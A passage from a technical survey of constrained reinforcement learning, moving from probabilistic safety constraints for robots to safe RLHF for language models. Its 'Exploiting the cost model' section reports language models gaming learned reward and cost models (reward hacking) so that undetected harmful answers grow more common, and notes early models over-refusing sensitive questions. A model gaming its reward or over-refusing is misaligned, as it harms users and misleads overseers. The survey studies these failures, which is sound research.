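In this basic form, an unsafe run contributes nothing because G is zero, so the learner gets the least information when its policy is least safe. If a policy has a 99 per cent chance of remaining safe at each step, only 0.7 per cent of its runs are safe for 500 steps, and the learner discards about 150 runs for each one it can use. This limitation comes from the estimate, not the gradient itself, because the sum of ∇log π_θ averages to zero over all runs. Replacing G by G − 1 therefore leaves the expected value unchanged but means that only the unsafe runs contribute.

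Chen and colleagues tested the basic form on a simulated agent that had to cross a square with five round obstacles. They multiplied the safety probability by a fixed weight and added it to the return. As expected, a higher weight made the agent safer and lowered its reward. Training one policy took 40,000 runs, but the most difficult setting took 2,000,000.

A follow-up by the same researchers, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, replaces part of G by a prediction. At step t, the learner already knows whether the run has been safe so far. Let G_t be 1 if it has and 0 otherwise, and let F(s_t, a_t) be the probability that all later states will be safe. Then

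∇Pr(safe) = E[ Σ_t G_t · F(s_t, a_t) · ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ].

F replaces the Q^π of the ordinary policy gradient. Every step before the first unsafe state now contributes to the gradient. In the two-state example, a run that ends in the hazard still provides a term for the choice in A.

The learner has to estimate F, and errors in that estimate distort the gradient. In the navigation task, the researchers used a curve with two learned parameters that depended on the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is much easier than learning F from raw sensor data. They prove that the prediction reduces variance, but only for a simplified sum that leaves out the factor ∇log π_θ. They describe lower variance in the complete estimate as an intuition, which their experiments support. When the required safety was 95 per cent, both forms approached that level, but the new form did so faster and varied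 less between runs.

### Counting unsafe steps instead of unsafe runs

An ordinary cost constraint can also guarantee a limit on unsafe runs, though it may be a very strict one. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run. N is at least 1 in every unsafe run and never more than T + 1, so

Pr(unsafe run) ≤ E[N] ≤ (T + 1) · Pr(unsafe run).

The first inequality means that any policy with E[N] ≤ δ is (1−δ)-safe. Wachi and colleagues call this condition a conservative approximation of the original constraint. The second inequality means that every (1−δ)-safe policy has E[N] ≤ δ(T + 1).

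For δ = 0.05 and runs of 1,000 steps, these two limits are 0.05 and 50 unsafe steps. Policy B from the beginning of this section has an unsafe run 2.5 per cent of the time, so it meets the 95 per cent safety requirement, but its average of 25 unsafe steps is 500 times the stricter limit. Policy A is never safe, but it has the same average and so meets the looser limit. No threshold on E[N] can therefore separate the two policies.

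Chen and colleagues also bound how much return can be lost by using the stricter limit. The best return is a concave function of the limit, so loosening the limit from δ to δ(T + 1) raises the best return by at most λδT, where λ is the correct multiplier at the stricter limit, measured per unsafe step. Every (1−δ)-safe policy meets the looser limit, so its return can exceed the best return under the stricter limit by at most the same amount. In the example, the bound is about 50λ, which is small only if avoiding unsafe steps reduces the return very little. The theorem also assumes that the learner can choose any action probabilities in every state.

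Assigning a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step in a run and 0 to every other step makes the expected cost equal to the chance of an unsafe run, so the methods for ordinary CMDPs apply. The policy may need an input showing whether the run has already become unsafe, unless the engineer ends the run at that point. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) goes further by giving the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. Its algorithm accepts a trained policy only if an upper confidence bound on the violation probability is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "UNRESOLVED", much as Thomas and colleagues' statistical test returns "No Solution Found".

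Chen and colleagues combine their gradient with a learned multiplier. As with the older multiplier methods, their safety theorem covers only the long-run average over training.

In a simulated moon landing, the researchers required the craft to stay below a set speed throughout the descent in 95 per cent of runs. An unconstrained learner kept to the speed limit in 84.3 per cent of landings, and one with a cumulative constraint in 89.0 per cent. The basic gradient reached 93.3 per cent and the version with predictions 95.3 per cent, with a return close to the unconstrained learner's.

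On the Safety Gym task where a car drives to goals, the version with predictions had a safety of 99.1 per cent and a return of 14.6, compared with 89.4 per cent and 7.9 for the cumulative constraint. With the Point robot, it was also safer (94.3 per cent compared with 89.4), but the returns of 6.8 and 5.6 were hardly distinguishable because both varied by about 6 between training runs. The fairest comparison is probably from the navigation task, where the researchers tried many fixed weights for both kinds of constraint. At the same level of whole-run safety, policies trained with the whole-run constraint generally earned more reward.

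### From mean and variance to the chance of excess cost

A strict limit on the chance of an unsafe run is hard to enforce by counting unsafe runs, because there are so few. If the chance is 2 per cent, a batch of 100 runs contains two unsafe ones on average, and 13 per cent of such batches contain none. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* presents a method called Canary, which limits the chance that a run's total cost X exceeds a threshold ℓ. Canary estimates this chance from the mean and variance of X, to which every run contributes.

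The method relies on Cantelli's inequality. Let J_C be the mean of X, σ its standard deviation, and a = ℓ − J_C the distance from the mean to the limit. If a is positive,

Pr(X ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + a²).

To prove this, let u ≥ 0. Whenever X reaches ℓ, (X − J_C + u)² is at least (a + u)². The expected value of (X − J_C + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability that X reaches ℓ is at most (σ² + u²)/(a + u)². This fraction is smallest at u = σ²/a, where it equals the bound above.

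For the chance to be at most δ, it is therefore enough that

a ≥ σ · √(1/δ − 1).

At δ = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the average cost must be seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

The mean and variance alone cannot give a tighter bound. If the limit is 100, the mean 30 and the standard deviation 10, the bound is 2 per cent. A policy with a cost of 100 in 2 per cent of runs and about 28.6 in the others has this mean and standard deviation, and it reaches the limit exactly 2 per cent of the time. If the costs were normally distributed, the chance of reaching the limit would be about one in a trillion.

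For some policies the bound is nearly useless. Policy B has a mean cost of 25 and a standard deviation of about 156. At a limit of 30, Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of a violation at 99.9 per cent, while the true probability is 2.5 per cent. For policy A, whose cost never varies, the bound is zero, which is exact.

Canary builds the inequality into CPO's update. This requires a forecast of the next policy's variance, and CPO can forecast only quantities that add up step by step. The mean does, but the square of the total cost doesn't do so in its usual form. If y_t is the cost accumulated before step t and c_t the cost at that step, then without discounting

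X² = Σ_t (c_t² + 2y_t c_t).

For two steps with costs of 1 and 2, the terms are 1 and 4 + 4, which add up to 9, the square of 3. Once y_t is part of the state, the learner can treat each term as an ordinary cost and forecast the sum from the current policy's data. It then takes the step with the best reward among those in the trust region that keep both the mean and the Cantelli bound within their limits. If no such step exists, it first brings the mean below ℓ and then reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint.

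Canary's main statistical advantage is that each estimate uses every run with a cost above zero. If each run has a 2 per cent chance of violation, a count of violations uses only about 20 runs from a batch of 1,000. Another common approach limits the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst δ share of runs, and it also uses only 20 runs here. If nearly all runs have some cost, as with energy use, Canary's relative error doesn't grow as δ shrinks. It loses this advantage when rare accidents are the only source of cost.

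The experiments required that at most 2 per cent of runs exceed the cost limit. In the three tasks, an ant had to run on a limited battery, a point robot had to reach goals between hazards, and an agent had to cross a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The researchers gave CPO a cost of 1 for each run that exceeded the cost limit. CVaR-CPO uses the same kind of update but limits the cost of the worst runs, and CPPO combines that limit with a learned multiplier. The table shows the chance of a violation in the second half of training, the share of 30 random seeds that met the 2 per cent limit, and the return.

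| Method | Ant | Point robot | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.00 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. On the ant task, CPO missed the limit by one percentage point and earned two and a half times as much as Canary. With a stricter target, CPO might have met the limit and still earned more than Canary, but the comparison used the same threshold for all methods. On the point robot's task, CVaR-CPO was as reliable as Canary and had a higher average return, although returns varied widely.

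The results don't confirm the guarantee either. Averaged over the second half of training, Canary violated its Cantelli constraint with every seed for both the ant and the point robot. The mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit for the ant and 5.0 for the point robot, instead of the required 7. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that the violation rates are at most 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. The actual rates were lower because the inequality is loose for these cost distributions. CPO's worst-case bound, which the method inherits, is infinite because the experiments didn't discount costs.

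Assuming a normal distribution would remove the excess caution but severely underestimate the risk. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation would understate the ant's violation rate by a factor of about two million, and the point robot's by about 30,000. Canary's error is much smaller and on the safe side. In a separate test on the frozen lake with 500 seeds, its violation rates settled at a quarter to half of the permitted rates.

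The low rates come from the later part of training. Earlier in the same test, the chance of a violation stayed at around 35 per cent for a while before it fell, whatever threshold the researchers set.

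## Safe training of language models: a threshold on harmful answers

Developers can limit a language model's harmful answers in much the same way as a robot's unsafe steps. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model as a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). Once the answer is complete, a reward model scores how helpful it is and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Both are usually neural networks trained on human judgments. Setting a threshold on the average cost makes the task a CMDP.

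### Where a language model spends its time

Within a single answer, each partial text can arise in only one way, by adding its tokens in order. Without discounting, the expected number of visits to it is

Pr(prompt) · π(token 1 | prompt) · π(token 2 | prompt, token 1) · …

A developer can calculate every factor after the first for any candidate model without sampling from it. For a robot, the corresponding factors depend on unknown transition probabilities. The learner still has to sample answers, because there are too many possible answers to add up all their costs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion answers of two tokens. In a longer conversation, the transitions also include the user's replies, whose probabilities are unknown.

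Sampling is much less dangerous with a language model than with a robot, because a harmful answer does no damage if nobody reads it or acts on it. A developer can have a candidate model write 10,000 answers on an isolated computer and count the harmful ones. Most methods for language models therefore aim for a safe final model and tolerate unsafe ones during training.

A language model can sometimes cause harm before its training ends. Chen and colleagues, whose log-barrier method keeps every policy safe, point out that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy a model from the middle of training. Human raters have to read the harmful answers. A model that runs commands or sends messages during training can do real damage, as a robot can.

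For most language models, though, the hard part is deciding which of the 10,000 answers are harmful, and the cost model is used for this.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains one reward model on people's overall preferences between answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, instead asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The raters first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer could be ranked as the more helpful of a pair but also the more harmful.

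Separating the questions made the raters more consistent. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings through the Bradley–Terry model,

Pr(A is more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Adding 5 to every cost leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so rankings alone can't determine where a threshold should be. Dai and colleagues therefore also used the safe and unsafe labels, adding a term to the training objective that pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

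Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost over prompts and answers instead. They used a learned multiplier with the update

λ ← λ · exp( αλ(J_C − d) ),

where J_C is a moving average of the measured costs. This rule keeps λ above zero, but it reacts slowly when λ is small. With α = 0.01, as in the first round of training, and an average cost 5 above the threshold, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.051, but from 0.1 only to 0.1005. A further penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model close to its starting point.

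Training began with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and went through three rounds. In each round, the researchers collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the latest model. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. The human ratings imply that the final model would beat Alpaca-7B in about 89 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

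These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the threshold, since the model also received three rounds of new data. A better test, judged by GPT-4, compared the first round, which used the learned multiplier, with training under seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme penalties improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did less well than the learned multiplier. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same sessions as the training prompts, so the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar attacks may be higher than 2.45 per cent.

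### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Learned reward and cost models can both be wrong. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) avoids them by using human feedback directly in each update. It treats a conversation as a CMDP with no fixed end, in which later steps count for less. Each step has hidden helpfulness and harmlessness scores between 0 and 1, and the discounted sum of the harmlessness scores must be at least b.

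Evaluators answer three yes-or-no questions: whether one conversation is more helpful than another, whether it is more harmless, and whether a single conversation is harmless enough. The method assumes that a known function, such as σ above, connects the hidden scores to the probability of each answer. Inverting this function turns votes into estimates of the scores. If 60 out of 100 evaluators prefer conversation A to conversation B, the estimated difference between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

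One version of the method estimates advantages. For every state s and action a, the agent produces one conversation that starts with a and another that follows the current policy throughout. The average estimated difference between the two is the advantage of a. The policy then changes to

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( η(A_r + λA_g)/(1−γ) ),

where A_r is the advantage in helpfulness, A_g the advantage in harmlessness, and η a step size. The multiplier λ rises when the evaluators' verdicts on single conversations imply too little harmlessness.

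After T updates, with M evaluators per question and conversations of length H, the average lost reward is at most a constant times

1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γ^H/(1−γ).

The terms come from limited training, limited votes and cutting conversations short. L measures how strongly an error in the vote share affects the estimated score. The same expression bounds the constraint violation, but only on average over all T policies.

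This version needs votes for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for real text. The other version shifts all the parameters in one random direction, and evaluators compare conversations from before and after the shift. It can use far fewer votes per update, but its guarantee is weaker. The training term shrinks only with the fourth root of T and grows with the number of state-action combinations. For the violation, the voting term also shrinks only with the fourth root of M, so halving it takes about 16 times as many evaluators.

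Liu and colleagues tested both versions on an artificial problem with 10 states and 4 actions, using simulated evaluators. The advantage version improved quickly and gained almost nothing from more than 64 evaluators per question. The nudging version learned much more slowly.

Chen and colleagues included the nudging version in their small language-model test, which used Qwen2.5-3B. They estimated that 43.5 per cent of the policies produced by the nudging version were unsafe, compared with none from their own barrier method. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the nudging version reached 2.94.

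That test also shows how many votes the method needs without a reward model, about 157 million over 300 updates. Each update required two comparisons for each of 512 pairs of answers and a verdict on harm for each of 1,024 single answers, with 256 evaluators voting each time. Chen and colleagues simulated these votes with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Collecting that many from human evaluators is impractical, so learned cost models are likely to remain in use.

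### Exploiting the cost model

A threshold on learned cost limits only the harm that the cost model detects. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models classified about 85 per cent of test answers correctly. Training can make the harmful answers they miss more common. Suppose there are seven equally common kinds of harmful answer, all of which earn extra reward, and the cost model misses one. Training then removes the six kinds that the cost model penalises and makes the seventh more common. The share of harmful answers that the cost model detects falls from six in seven to zero.

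Papers on reward models call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes experiments in which a large "gold" model stands in for human judgment and a smaller model learns to imitate it. Optimising the smaller model's score nearly always raises that score, but does not always raise the gold model's score. With a safety threshold, the problem arises because the cost model learned from the answers of earlier policies, and the new policy writes different ones. The same shift in visited states makes a robot's next policy hard to check.

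The clearest measurements come from simulated robots, where researchers know the true cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compared a multiplier method that used the true cost with methods that inferred it from preferences, on six tasks with a cost limit of 20. The method with the true cost finished between 18.5 and 20.8. PPO-BT, one of the inferring methods, exceeded the limit on every task, with costs from 20.4 to 28.2. The paper's own method stayed between 17.8 and 20.7, so better inference removed most of the excess. These results show that learned costs can lead to unsafe policies, but they don't separate exploitation of the learned cost from ordinary estimation error.

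Errors can also make a model too cautious. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. These models had higher harmlessness scores than nearly all the answers in the comparison data, so the preference model was scoring answers unlike most of those it was trained on. A threshold helps because λ falls once the average cost is below it, so the model gains less from becoming even more cautious.

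*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that constraints reduce reward hacking because the algorithm penalises any attempt to gain reward by breaking them. This holds only for violations that the cost model detects, so the policy may still gain reward through undetected ones.

A better solution is to keep collecting labels from the current model, as Dai and colleagues did in every round. Their 2.45 per cent figure is good evidence for this approach because it comes from human raters rather than the cost model. A statistical test at the end is less helpful, because an error in the cost model affects the test as much as the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* trains against a pessimistic limit and then applies the same kind of test as Thomas and colleagues,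 which can show with high confidence only that the average learned cost is below the threshold. It also trains the cost model without the safe and unsafe labels, so a cost of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

### Correcting the measured rate

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, obtained some of the strongest recent results by correcting the cost before comparing it with the threshold. The model answered prompts that combined text and images. It was required to give real help on at most 10 per cent of harmful requests and to refuse at most 10 per cent of harmless ones. A 4-billion-parameter open model estimated the probability that an answer gave real help and the probability that it was a refusal.

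A scoring model can rank answers by harm well and still get the overall rate of harmful answers wrong. If it overstates the rate by b, a multiplier that has settled at a positive value holds the true rate b below the limit. In Han's tests, the scoring model overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so meeting the 10 per cent limit would have required a true rate of minus 6 per cent. Because that was impossible, the multiplier for refusals kept climbing and pushed the language model to answer more, although it was refusing only about 2 per cent of harmless requests.

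The usual training algorithm, GRPO, added a further problem because it can cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) times this probability. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when λ = 0, and 0 and −2 when λ = 4, but GRPO converts both pairs to +1 and −1. With this flaw, a model trained with a limit ended up slightly more harmful than one trained without, at 10.2 per cent against 8.9.

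To fix the division, Han standardised reward and cost separately before applying λ. Han corrected the rates by fitting a curve to answers that a stronger model had labelled. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to roughly one percentage point. The table shows averages over three training runs, with harm measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts and refusals on 100 harmless prompts that looked risky.

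| Training | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected rates | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected rates | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The correction accounts for most of the reduction in harm, but it also increases wrong refusals. The same model supplied the labels for the correction and judged the final answers, which might have favoured the method. But when a different judge supplied the labels, the harm rate rose only from 6.1 to 6.6 per cent. The bias on harmful answers also changed as the model learned, so a correction based on the starting model alone could have become outdated. Han therefore collected labels from several stages of a training run.

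### Rare harms behind a good average

Even with a perfect cost model, safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. Safe RLHF makes this worse by giving safe answers negative costs. If 90 per cent of answers have a cost of −5 and the rest have a cost of +15, the average is −3, which meets the stricter threshold although one answer in ten is harmful. A model whose answers all have a cost of −2.9 would fail that threshold even though none of them is harmful. Han's limits avoid this problem because they apply to rates, but a rate counts a mild insult the same as instructions for a weapon if both are above the cutoff.

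In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. They sort both sets of costs and measure how far the new model's are below the starting model's at each rank. They can also give more weight to the worst answers. When they put all the weight on the worst answers, 97 per cent of answers were safe according to the learned cost model, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF.

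An independent judge found a smaller difference on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The same version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6 per cent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 per cent, a gap well within the variation between training runs. A version with gradually rising weights did better: it was less harmful on 30.4 per cent and more harmful on 20.7 per cent. Putting more weight on the worst answers seems to help only modestly.

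Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of bad cases directly, in supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. For each of 5,000 safe example answers, they measure how much less likely the answer has become, as a rise Δ in its negative log-probability. At most 5 per cent of examples may have a Δ above 0.1. Counting examples gives no useful gradient, so with their settings the method requires that

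average of max(0, 10Δ) ≤ 0.05.

This is still an average, but improvements on some examples can no longer offset losses on others. Any example with a Δ above 0.1 contributes more than 1, so at most 5 per cent of examples can have a Δ that large.

In one test, half of the fine-tuning data for Qwen-3.5-4B was harmful answers and half was school mathematics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 63.7 per cent of the test prompts. After constrained fine-tuning, the figure was 36.0 per cent, close to the 35.0 per cent before fine-tuning. The constrained model also learned less mathematics, with an accuracy of 26.7 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint preserves the starting model's behaviour, including its faults. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.6 per cent of the prompts before fine-tuning and 79.4 per cent after constrained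 fine-tuning.

A limit on every example would be even stricter, but it may not generalise to new prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports a test in which such limits changed a model's behaviour on the training examples but not on held-out ones.

Language models can write answers quickly, which also makes it practical to test for rare harms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that severe harm occurs in fewer than one answer in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent test answers without a single case. The result holds only for the kind of prompts in the test, and only if the judge recognises severe harm. Han's corrected model gave harmful answers to 4.8 per cent of the main test prompts, but to 12.8 per cent on HADES, a set of attacks that hide the request in specially optimised images. The training reduced the rate on HADES from 28.9 per cent without limits, but the rate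 was still above the 10 per cent limit.
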